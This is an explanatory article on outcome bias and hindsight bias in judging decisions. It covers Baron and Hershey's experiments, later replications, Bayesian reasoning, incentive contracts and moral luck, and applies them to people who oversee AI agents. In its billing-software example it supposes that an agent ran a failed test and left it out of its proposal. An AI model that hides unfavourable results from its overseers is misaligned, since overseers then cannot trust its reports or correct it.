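# Outcome Bias in Judging Decisions Whose Results Were Partly Luck

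## What is outcome bias, and how does it differ from hindsight bias?

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was a matter of chance. Hindsight bias is a related error about likelihood. Once people know that something happened, they think it was easier to predict than it was. The classic experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975 and those on outcome bias from 1988. Both errors matter when people review past decisions, as courts do in malpractice suits, managers do in annual appraisals, and companies now have to do with the people who supervise AI systems.

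The standard example comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). A 55-year-old man has a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The reader then grades the physician's decision on a scale from clearly correct to inexcusable.

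The two versions differ only in their last sentence, so a reader should judge the decision to operate the same way in both. A rough calculation shows why the outcome shouldn't affect that judgment. Without surgery, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, operating gives him a 92% chance of fifteen more years and an 8% chance of none, for an average of 13.8 years. This average, which weights each possible result by its probability, is the expected value of the choice, measured here in years of life. A patient who dreads dying in surgery might still reasonably prefer the ten painful years (Baron and Hershey chose 8% because pilot tests suggested that it made the decision look difficult). But the calculation already includes the 8% risk of death, so its result is the same whether or not the man dies.

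Decision quality means how good a choice was given the options, information and odds available when the person made it. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". One judges a bet by the stakes and the odds, but participants in Baron and Hershey's study graded the physician lower when the patient died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reported the same result with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending.

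Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision as better or worse because of its result when the result adds nothing to what the reviewer knows about the decision-maker's information or reasoning. Looser definitions leave out that condition, but when the result does add something, changing the judgment may be sensible.

### A mistake about likelihood

Hindsight bias affects a different judgement, that of how likely the event was. A reader with this bias who learns that the man died will rate the risk higher than people who have not heard the ending, or will feel that a competent physician should have seen the death coming. Researchers identify the bias by comparison with a foresight judgement, one made without knowing the result. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60% chance of winning the presidency,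 and who decided after his victory that the chance in August had been at least 80%.

In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) distinguish hindsight bias, a cognitive error that distorts a belief about the past, from outcome bias, an evaluative error that distorts a judgment of someone's conduct. Outcome bias therefore depends on whether the result was good or bad, whereas hindsight bias requires only that the reviewer know the result.

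Hindsight bias can make people remember their forecasts as better than they were, which is how popular accounts often describe it, but it also occurs when people have no earlier forecast to remember. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 article, gave students in Israel a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. The students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than the students who had not. Each student judged the war only once, so misremembered forecasts could not explain the difference. *How many hindsight biases are there?*, by Blank, Nestler and colleagues, separates hindsight bias into three components: memory distortion,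 the impression that an event had to happen, and the impression that one could have foreseen it.

This correction matters in practice for anyone who reviews other people's decisions, because a reviewer who is new to a case and never made a forecast about it can still be fully subject to hindsight bias.

### Two routes from a result to a grade

Baron and Hershey use a diagram to relate outcome bias to hindsight bias. It shows two ways that knowing the result of a decision can affect how a reviewer grades it. The result can affect the grade directly. It can also change how probable the reviewer thinks the result was, which is hindsight bias, and that changed probability can then affect the grade. Baron and Hershey wanted to study the direct effect, so they tried to block the indirect one by stating the odds in the text.

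On the longer path, the reasoning may be sound after the first step. Suppose the man dies and a reviewer comes to believe the risk was more like 30%. At that risk, the expected value of surgery falls to 10.5 years, hardly better than doing nothing, and a low grade for the physician would be defensible. But the physician faced a risk of 8%, so the reviewer has graded a different decision from the one the physician made.

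Either error can occur alone. A reviewer with only outcome bias might say that the risk was 8% and that nobody could have known which patients would die, but still call the decision bad because the patient died. Another reviewer might become convinced that the death was clearly predictable from the case notes, yet give the death itself no weight. This is hindsight bias alone, and it may not change the reviewer's grade for the physician. Someone who now puts the risk at 12%, and thinks a 12% risk well worth taking, will give the same grade as before.

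How the two biases combine in practice is less settled. About two weeks after the 2012 Olympics closed, Blank and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and Germany. They asked them to rate, on four-point scales, how well the London Games had gone, how foreseeable a good result had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London had been. Among the 275 people in the main analysis, each extra point of perceived success was associated with a rating of the decision about 0.6 points higher. Each extra point of foreseeability was associated with a rating 0.15 points higher in Britain and 0.23 in Germany. Almost none of the link between success and the rating ran through foreseeability. That part was 0.04 points in Britain and 0.03 in Germany, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Blank and colleagues therefore favor a model in which perceived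 success and foreseeability affect the rating separately, though they expect the answer to vary from case to case.

These are correlations. Respondents could not be assigned to a failed Olympics, and people who were fond of London may have rated everything higher. The survey also had no group that judged in foresight, so it measured how foreseeable the outcome felt but not how mistaken that feeling was. *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, a 2018 conference poster by Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues, had the advantage of using scenarios with different endings. In one, 87 people judged a couple who had put their life savings into a mutual fund. The result changed how people rated the decision, but their judgements of how likely the investment was to gain explained none of that effect. In another scenario, about a gun-control law, likelihood judgements explained a small part of the effect.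 The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the Olympic survey.

Evidence for the longer path comes mostly from questions about fault. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, wrote a story about a strawberry farmer who expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens for her workers. Either the river stays low, or a freak storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. The 169 readers blamed her more after the flood. The statistics suggest a chain: readers who learned of the flood thought she had had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, hence that she was more negligent, hence that she deserved more blame. Once Kneer and Skoczeń allowed for those steps, no clear direct effect on blame remained. Punishment was different. Judgements of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third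 of the effect there, and the rest came straight from the result. (The readers always answered the probability questions first, which may have nudged them towards consistent answers about blame.)

The wording of the question probably explains much of the disagreement. Calling someone negligent means that they should have been aware of a substantial risk, so probability is part of the word's meaning. "Was it a good decision?" doesn't prompt people to consider probability. It is also ambiguous, as Blank and colleagues point out, because "decision" can mean the process of choosing or the whole episode, including its outcome. Diners who enjoyed the fish call ordering it a good decision, and nobody accuses them of bias. In the Olympic survey, the three questions about the process (was it transparent, fair, responsible?) grouped together statistically, but the question of whether London was "overall"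 a good decision did not group with them. A reviewer asked only to grade "the decision" may be grading either the process or the whole episode.

### Who knew what

Whether the result adds nothing, as the definition requires, depends on who had which information. Baron and Hershey distinguish Actor Information, which only the decision-maker knew when deciding, from Judge Information, which only the reviewer knows when reviewing, and Joint Information, which both have. In the heart case, the 8% and the life expectancies are Joint Information, and the ending is Judge Information. Baron and Hershey wrote the story so that there would be no Actor Information.

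If the person being judged may have known something relevant that the reviewer does not, an experimenter cannot tell a bias from a reasonable inference. Mitchell and Kalb (1981) had nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or came to no harm. Those who learned of a fall judged a fall to have been more probable than the other readers did. This may have been hindsight bias, but as Baron and Hershey observe, a nurse at the bedside would have known whether the patient was alert or slept fitfully, and the readers did not. A fall is some evidence that the patient was restless, and so that the nurse ignored a warning. A reader who judges her more harshly for that reason is making an inference that may be sound.

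A clean test therefore has to give the reviewer everything the actor knew, so that the reviewer can learn nothing more about the actor from the result and any change in the grade is an error. To close other gaps, Baron and Hershey used money gambles and told readers to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled them. In a later set of medical cases, they specified that the hospital's staff always carried out the procedure, so that a death could not be a sign of the physician's clumsiness. Readers may still not believe that the physician knew only what the page states, and Baron and Hershey could not prevent this. They answer that a reviewer who disbelieves it without good reason is still judging with a bias. That seems right by definition, but it means that their experiments may partly measure distrust of the story. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer rarely has everything the actor knew, so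 a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision.

### An approval that went wrong

The same distinctions apply to people who supervise AI. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as running code or sending messages. An overseer is a person, sometimes with help from AI, who approves, refuses or scores the agent's proposed actions before anyone knows their results. Suppose an agent looking after a company's billing software proposes a change that would save the staff two hours of work. The company's records show that 2 in 100 changes of this type fail, and that a failure takes about 20 hours to repair. The overseer reads the proposal and the records, then approves the change. The expected value of approving is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 20, a gain of nearly 1.6 hours. The change fails, and a week later a reviewer carries out an audit, which is a later review of whether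 the approval was sound. By then everybody in the office knows that the failure took 20 hours to repair.

With outcome bias, the reviewer could accept the 2% risk but still mark the approval down because of the hours lost. With hindsight bias, the reviewer could reread the proposal, find a line about an outdated library, and conclude that the risk was plainly nearer 20%. At 20%, approving has an expected loss of 2.4 hours, which makes the overseer appear careless. Nobody in the experiments above graded an overseer, so it is an inference that reviewers would make these mistakes here. But the case resembles the heart operation in that the odds were known, the choice was defensible and the result was unlucky.

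Unlike in the physician's case, two parties acted here, and they may have had different information. If the agent ran a test that failed and left it out of the proposal, the failed test counts against the proposal, but it counts against the approval only if the overseer should have asked to see the tests.

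## When should a result change our view of the decision behind it?

A result should change a reviewer's view of a decision if, given what the reviewer already knows, good decisions would lead to that result more or less often than bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose a reviewer knows only that a decision-maker comes from a group in which half the people are careful and half are careless. Careful people's choices fail 10% of the time, and careless people's choices fail 30% of the time. If 100 people of each type make one choice each, the careful people produce 10 failures and the careless people produce 30. If the decision-maker's choice failed, she is one of 40 people, 10 of whom are careful, so the probability that she is careful drops from 50% to 25%. If her choice succeeded, she is one of 160 people,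 90 of whom are careful, so the probability rises only to about 56%.

As a formula:

P(careful | failure) = P(careful) × P(failure | careful) ÷ P(failure)

The calculation is often easier with odds. After a result, the odds that a person is careful equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if she is careful divided by its probability if she is careless. For a failure this ratio is 0.10/0.30, so even odds become 1 to 3. For a success it is 0.90/0.70, so even odds become 9 to 7. A second, independent failure would make the odds 1 to 9, or a 10% probability that she is careful, so a reviewer can learn much more from a long record than from a single result.

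A failure changes a person's mark more than a success does because failures are rarer. Across the whole group the changes cancel out, since the 20% who fail each lose 25 points and the 80% who succeed each gain 6.25. A reviewer who lowers marks after failures but doesn't raise them after successes will therefore rate the group too low on average.

The size of the change depends heavily on the failure rates. If careless choices fail 12% of the time instead of 30%, one failure lowers the probability that the person was careful only to about 45%. The failure may be just as expensive and upsetting, but it is very weak evidence of carelessness. The proportion of careful people in the group also matters. With the original failure rates, if 90% of the group are careful, someone whose choice has failed is still 75% likely to be careful.

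Now suppose the reviewer reads the file and verifies that the choice carried a 10% risk, that the decision-maker checked everything she should have, and that her reasoning was sound. Careless people fail more often because they skip checks or misread the odds, but she did neither. This choice would have failed 10% of the time whether a careful or a careless person made it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Reading the file may well have raised the reviewer's opinion of her, but the result should not change it any further. The heart operation is a case like this.

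### What a reviewer cannot see

Most reviewers have an incomplete record of the decision, so the result can give them some of the missing information. A reviewer who doesn't know what odds an engineer faced should think an accident was more probable if one happened than if none did. When a reviewer knows only the result, Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that bad decisions caused a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident.

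Results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their reviewers. An employee who skipped a safety check can write in the file that she carried it out, making her file look the same as a careful colleague's. It is harder for her to hide the result of skipping the check, such as a burst pump. If the reviewer thinks the file is worthless, a failure justifies the full drop from 50% to 25% in the estimated chance that she was careful. If the reviewer trusts most of the file, the remaining difference in failure rates between careful and careless people may be more like 10% against 12%.

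This argument also challenged some of the research on outcome bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when judging by outcomes is justified and criticized earlier studies for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because careless decisions fail, a decision that failed must have been careless. He also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias.

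The fallacy is real, but results are still relevant. A failure never proves carelessness, but it makes carelessness more likely whenever careless choices fail more often than careful ones. The mistake is to ignore how likely carelessness was before the failure. A reviewer would make this mistake by calling the decision-maker careless in the example where she is still 75% likely to be careful. Hershey and Baron's criticism therefore still applies to experiments like the one with the nurses and the bed railing.

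People can also learn from a result about the odds they will face next time. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition is evidence that the deck contains many red cards, while someone who draws one from an ordinary deck and puts it back learns nothing. The evidence from the unknown deck is useful only for later draws.

Baron and Hershey tested whether people make this distinction. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing which of two decks to draw from for the pair, with each of them winning $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors nobody knew. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. The pair won both draws in one version and lost both in the other.

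If every mix of colors was equally likely at the start, drawing one red card raises the chance of another red from the mystery deck to about two-thirds, and drawing one black card lowers it to about one-third. The chance with the ordinary deck is one-half, so switching was a mistake for the student who had won and a good move for the student who had lost. Participants tended to judge the students the opposite way. Of the 29 who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Only a few mentioned that the first card gave information about the deck.

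The same distinction applies to the overseer who approved a change to the billing software. When the change fails, the company's record goes from 2 failures in 100 to 3 in 101, so the estimated risk of the next change rises to almost 3%. The expected gain from approving the next change falls from nearly 1.6 hours to about 1.35, so approval is still the better choice. The new estimate is useful for later decisions, but the overseer could not have used it when approving the change that failed.

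### Paying people for results

Incentives are a separate reason to use results, because people who expect to answer for what happens may take more care beforehand. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyzed an employer who cannot see a worker's effort, only a payoff that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. A fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on results provides one, but it also exposes the worker to luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. The best contract balances the incentive against the risk.

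In a simple version that leaves out the dislike of risk, suppose that a worker would need $100 to make up for the effort of taking care, and that care lowers the chance of failure from 30% to 10%. A bonus for success must exceed $500 to make care worthwhile, because care raises the chance of getting it by only 20 percentage points. The employer can work this out too, and so knows that anyone offered $600 will take care. When one of these workers fails, the employer can be sure that the cause was bad luck, but withholds the bonus anyway. If employers forgave failures for this reason, workers would learn to expect it and would no longer have a reason to take care.

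Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, calls this surprising. The best contract has the form it would have if the employer were inferring effort from the result, although the employer already knows what effort the contract will produce. When the employer wants high effort (H) and the alternative is low effort (L), the best pay s for a result x satisfies:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

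Here u′ is the value to the worker of one more dollar. It shrinks as pay rises, so the left-hand side increases with pay. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets the strength of the incentive. The fraction is the probability of the result under low effort divided by its probability under high effort, which is the inverse of the likelihood ratio in the reviewer's calculation. With failure rates of 10% under high effort and 30% under low effort, the bracket is −2 for a failure and about +0.22 for a success. Pay therefore falls well below the baseline after a failure and rises slightly above it after a success, much as the reviewer's opinion did.

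A less informative result should change a reviewer's beliefs less, but an employer who relies on it to motivate people has to attach more money to it. If careless work fails 12% of the time, care raises the chance of success by only two points, and the bonus has to exceed $5,000. A large penalty under such a scheme doesn't mean anyone thinks the worker did something very wrong.

Holmström's main theorem concerns which facts should affect pay. According to the informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell also reached in 1979, a further signal is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. If x is the result the employer already uses and y is the further signal, y is worthless when

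f(x, y | effort) = g(x | effort) × h(y | x)

In words, once the employer knows x, the probability of y no longer depends on effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper on the theorem, describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in this field.

Holmström's examples are mostly about filtering out luck. Farm workers should not bear the loss of a crop destroyed by a natural disaster, beyond the share of the risk they would carry anyway. A repairman should receive more if the part that broke was outside his control than if he looked after it. The performance of other workers in the same conditions can also show how much of a bad year was due to those conditions.

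By the same principle, a worse result doesn't justify a harsher judgment if the decision had no effect on how bad the result was. Holmström considers a householder whose precautions can prevent a break-in but don't affect how much the burglars take or damage. If break-ins happen to 10% of careful householders and 30% of careless ones, the likelihood ratio is one-third whether the theft is small or ruinous. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible, which gives the householder a reason to lock up, and pay for the rest of the damage however large it is.

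A severe failure is stronger evidence of carelessness when carelessness makes large failures especially likely. In an example that Holmström takes from the economist James Mirrlees, results follow a bell curve and effort moves the whole curve upwards. If care raises the average by one standard deviation, a result one standard deviation below the careful average is about 1.6 times as likely under careless work. A result four standard deviations below it is about 33 times as likely. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest that severe consequences can be a clue to the degree of negligence. This depends on the type of failure, so a reviewer needs some reason to think that carelessness would have made this failure bigger, not just more likely.

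All of this assumes that the employer cannot see the work. If the employer can, Holmström points out, the contract can require the right action and penalize anything else. Making pay depend on luck as well would then add risk without improving anyone's behavior. Similarly, a reviewer with a complete and trustworthy file learns nothing more from the result. Baron and Hershey mention that even then, punishing according to consequences might set clearer precedents for other people. That would be a reason to base penalties on results, but it would not make the decision any worse.

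Results can also determine which decisions get reviewed without affecting how those decisions are graded. Holmström shows that, because investigations cost money, it can make sense to pay for one only when the result is bad enough. Many organizations do something like this when they hold an inquiry after an accident. But such inquiries miss careless decisions that happened to succeed. In the group of 200, 70 of the 100 careless choices succeeded, so an inquiry into every failure would miss them. Investigating at random, which is Holmström's alternative, would reach some of them.

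Paying for results can also do harm. Holmström describes how Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day and tightened their goals, until some of them opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The bank paid $185 million in penalties. He is concerned more generally with jobs that combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are hard to measure, such as safety. Strong rewards for the easily measured task draw time away from the other, and if the other can't be measured at all, it can be best to attach no reward to either. A worker's results may therefore be a poor basis for pay even when they are evidence of effort.

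### Quality, competence and blame

Reviewers often combine three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the decision was good. A result can help a reviewer find out what the decision-maker knew and what the odds were, but it can't change either. The second is whether the person is competent. This concerns many decisions, including future ones, so a failure can count against someone if the file doesn't show how carefully they work. The third is how much blame or compensation is due, which may depend on the harm itself. A company might owe its customers money for an outage that was nobody's fault. A reviewer could consistently find that the overseer's approval was sound, that the overseer is as competent as everyone thought before the failure, and that the company should pay for the damage.

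Blame is the most disputed of these matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces the modern debate to two articles by the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Both start from the appealing idea that we can judge people morally only for what they control, then describe cases in which we seem to judge them for things outside their control.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel compares two outcomes for a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If no child runs into the road, the driver will blame himself slightly for the neglect, if he thinks about it at all. If a child does run out and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs out. Nagel also argues that the difference is more than an emotional reaction to bad news, because people can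 state it before they know the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, as he hurries upstairs, that whether he has been careless or done something terrible depends on what he finds.

Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, overall blame is roughly the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. On that account, a driver who was not at fault deserves no blame, however terrible the accident. Nagel finds choices under uncertainty more difficult. The leader of a failed revolution bears some responsibility for the punishments his followers suffer, but he would have been a hero if it had succeeded. Here the result seems able to turn a favorable verdict into an unfavorable one. Nagel doesn't claim to have made sense of this. He admits that it seems irrational to hold people responsible for the part of a result that is due to fate, but he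 thinks that if we consistently refused to do so, we could judge them for hardly anything.

Williams's best-known case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not. Williams calls this feeling "agent-regret" (the agent is the person who acted), and it may include a wish to make amends. The case gives the driver reason to feel differently from a bystander, and perhaps to offer the family something, but it doesn't show that he deserves blame. Williams goes further with the case of an artist who leaves his family to paint. On Williams's account, how the work turns out can justify the artist's choice.

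According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Enoch replied in 2019 that luck should not affect blame. He gives the example of a basketball coach who has to choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether her choice was rational from the probabilities she had, without knowing whether the ball went in. Since this familiar kind of judgment ignores luck, moral judgment could too. Enoch then argues that it should, because we care about how people will behave in future, and how well someone chose given the probabilities she had is a better guide to that than whether her choice succeeded.

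The second step is open to question, because someone who can't see the hand may have to predict from the winnings, as the reviewer with no file did. Blame may also have purposes other than prediction. But Enoch seems to be right when the reviewer knows what the person knew, and even Nagel accepts that one can assess a decision by what was knowable at the time. The two disagree over whether some further moral judgment has to wait for the result, but a review of decision quality doesn't need to settle that.

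### A test for bias

A reviewer can check whether a result is having more influence than it should in four steps:

1. Decide which question the review is meant to answer. If the question is what someone owes for the harm, the result may properly count for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence, and the remaining steps don't apply.
2. Name what the result could reveal that the file does not, such as an unrecorded warning or a check that never took place. If there is nothing, any change in the grade is bias.
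3. If there is something, estimate how often good and bad decisions of this type end this way, and apply Bayes' rule. The estimates should come from past records or from people who don't know the result, because hindsight bias could otherwise turn a 12% failure rate into a 30% one.
4. Compare the change in the reviewer's opinion with the change the calculation supports.

Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a decision-maker is careful, in a group where careful people's decisions fail 10% of the time and careless people's fail 30% of the time. One failure should lower the reviewer's confidence to 25%. If it falls to 10%, the extra 15 points are bias. The failure rates will usually be rough guesses, so this comparison can catch only large errors. We can still ask whether the same reviewer would have become slightly more confident if the decision had succeeded.

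In the billing case, the agent may have run a test that failed and not reported it, which is a good reason to check its logs. If the logs show no such test, and the overseer had no other warning, the later failure should not lower the grade for the approval.

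## Do people grade the same decision differently when chance decides the result?

People do grade the same decision differently when chance decides the result. Baron and Hershey found this outcome bias in all five of their 1988 experiments, even though they told participants everything the decision-maker knew. Two later teams found it with hundreds or thousands of people. Many of the 1988 students gave a decision the same grade after a good result and a bad one, but when the two grades differed, the grade after the good result was usually higher.

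In Experiment 1, Baron and Hershey paid 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to grade 15 medical decisions, including the heart operation. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). They reminded the students to judge "the quality of thinking that went into" each decision. Each student graded both endings of a case, with other cases in between.

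Students graded seven pairs of cases that differed only in whether the treatment worked, and they graded the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They gave the physician's decision to operate on the heart an average grade of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the 140 comparisons, students graded the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and both the same 46% of the time.

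Students may have suspected that the physician knew something that wasn't in the story. That is less likely when the patient chose the operation himself, but the bias still appeared in those cases. It was smaller, at 0.48 points compared with 0.80 when the physician chose.

One group of cases has a right answer. A patient has one of two equally likely diseases, A or B. Surgery always cures A, while the treatment for B works one time in three. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, and Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. If treating the wrong disease always fails, either test leads to a cure for about 59% of patients, so a physician who picks Test 1 should get a grade of 0, meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The students' average grades were about right when the patient recovered (−0.07 and −0.22, depending on which disease the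 test indicated) but too harsh when the treatment failed (−1.30 and −1.35). Baron and Hershey had no group that graded the decisions without knowing the result, and students might not have answered 0 even then.

Only one pair showed no sign of bias. A physician ordered a worthless test for a foot infection, then prescribed an antibiotic even though the test was negative. The average grade for ordering the test was 1.15 when the antibiotic worked and 1.20 when it didn't. Perhaps students ignored the result because the test hadn't affected it, but a single pair graded by 20 people is weak evidence for that.

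### Gambles and missed winnings

In Experiment 3, which used the roulette gambles mentioned earlier, 40 students graded 16 choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In some cases, a man who visits a place where he is thinking of buying property can choose either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300 as his prize for visiting. Taking the gamble is reasonable because its expected value is $240, but preferring the certain $200 is reasonable too. When he took the gamble, students graded his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

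Over the four pairs of this kind, winning raised the grade by 9.91 points. Surgery cases on the same scale, in Experiment 2, had produced effects of between 4 and 5 points. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the bias comes mainly from distrust of the story. Nobody can have inside knowledge of a fair roulette wheel, yet the effect was about twice as large. (The cases differed in other ways too, and different students graded them.)

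Gambles also let Baron and Hershey test whether the result of the rejected option affects how people judge a decision. Medical cases can't test this because nobody usually knows what would have happened to a patient under the other choice. The man at Quiet Pond Cottages learns how the gamble came out even if he refuses it. When he took the certain $200, students gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, although he received $200 in both cases.

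These missed winnings had an average effect of 5.03 points, about half that of results the person actually received. In 46.5% of comparisons, students gave the higher grade to the person who had missed nothing, and in 13.2% they gave it to the person who had missed a win. Baron and Hershey compare this to an investor who decides against a stock and then follows its price, pleased when it falls and annoyed when it rises. So someone who turns down a risk can also get a worse grade through bad luck, provided the reviewer finds out what the risk would have paid.

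### Why a death might make an operation look worse

Baron and Hershey suggested that a result draws attention to the arguments that match it. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death stands out more as an argument against surgery. A reviewer who tries to ignore the death and weigh the arguments again may still give that risk too much weight. Fischhoff had found something similar in his study of hindsight, where the facts readers considered relevant depended on the ending they had read.

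Experiment 2 tested this idea with 41 students. After grading each decision, they rated the importance of four considerations from 0 (irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). For surgery, two of these were that the operation might cause death, which would be worse than living ten more years, and that it might succeed, which would be better. The other two framed the same comparisons in terms of not operating. Baron and Hershey added up the ratings of considerations for the decision and subtracted the ratings of those against it. If the explanation is right, this score should be higher after a success than after a failure.

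It was higher when a physician had chosen surgery. There was no reliable difference when the patient had chosen surgery or when the case was about a cancer test, although the result had changed the grades in all three groups of cases. Baron and Hershey also asked how desirable it would be to live ten more years in pain, on a scale where death in surgery was 0 and a successful operation was 100. A student could make a successful operation look wiser by rating those ten years lower. Again, only the physicians' surgery cases showed this shift.

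The gambles gave a similarly incomplete result. Winning or losing changed how important students considered the arguments. What a refused gamble would have paid changed the grades they gave, but did not reliably change how important they considered the arguments.

Baron and Hershey concluded that attention explains only part of the bias, and they could not say why physicians' surgery decisions were different. How much of the bias attention explains remains unclear. With about 40 students in each experiment, a modest shift in attention could easily have gone undetected. But students rated the arguments after grading the decision, so some may have chosen importance ratings to fit their grades.

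Baron and Hershey suggested two other explanations, which they did not test directly. One is that people overuse a rule that normally works. They see others punished for bad results, so they may take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision even when they have all the relevant facts. The other is that people treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

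The cancer cases in Experiment 2 also contain a larger mistake that has little to do with results. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, even a positive X-ray would raise the probability to only about 17%, which is too low to justify treatment, so the physician should not order it.

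Students preferred the physician who ordered the X-ray, even though skipping it was correct. The physician who skipped it scored −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer, while the physician who ordered it scored 16.8 and 11.2. So a correct decision with a lucky result scored well below an incorrect decision with an unlucky one. Hiding the results from these students would have removed the outcome bias, but they would still have preferred the physician who made the wrong decision.

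### Larger samples

Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart case online because 20 students were too few for a precise estimate. They registered their predictions and analysis plans in advance, then randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Before grading the decision, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the story, including what percentage of patients die from the operation. The bias is therefore unlikely to come from people who overlooked the 8% risk of death.

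The 692 participants gave an average grade of 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Aiyer and colleagues express the differences as effect sizes (d), the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect was 0.77 for patients' decisions and 1.10 for physicians'. Physicians and patients got almost the same grade when the operation succeeded, but physicians got a lower grade than patients when it failed. In this case, at least, people judged a decision that turned out badly by chance more harshly if someone had made it for another person.

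Participants' grades also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after a success (0.81). The grade for a decision that turns out badly may therefore depend more on who reviews it.

The result also affected other judgments. Participants who read about a success were more inclined to think most people would have gone ahead with the operation than those who read about a failure (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). In an exploratory analysis, this difference accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias. Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible for the decision after a success than after a failure, the opposite of what we would expect if people were mainly looking for someone to blame.

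*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample, with 2,058 people in the United States who were given more than 500 questions over four rounds. One question was about the heart operation, and each person saw one ending. But the versions also differed in risk, with 8% of patients dying from the operation in the successful version and 2% in the fatal one. On the assumptions used earlier for this case, the physician whose patient died had chosen a gamble worth an average of 14.7 years of life, compared with 13.8 for the physician whose patient survived.

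The physician with the worse odds got the higher average grade, 1.66 versus 0.88. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The odds alone favored the other physician, so outcome bias was strong enough to reverse the order of the two decisions. The initial difference of 0.78 points probably understates the bias, since the lower risk should have raised the grade for the fatal operation. Measuring by how much would require a version in which both operations carried the same risk.

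Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as if it were each participant, based on that person's other survey answers. These simulated participants all approved of the operation, and their grades did not differ significantly between the two versions. The model may still have outcome bias, because such uniform approval left little room for the result to affect the grades. The simulated participants were unusually favorable to medicine in general. In another question, only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine, compared with about 45% of the real people.

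All three studies used the same seven-point range for the heart operation, so readers can compare their averages, although Toubia and colleagues changed the wording at the ends of the scale.

| Study | Who chose surgery | After success | After failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
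| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first round | Physician | 1.66 (8% risk) | 0.88 (2% risk) | 0.78 |

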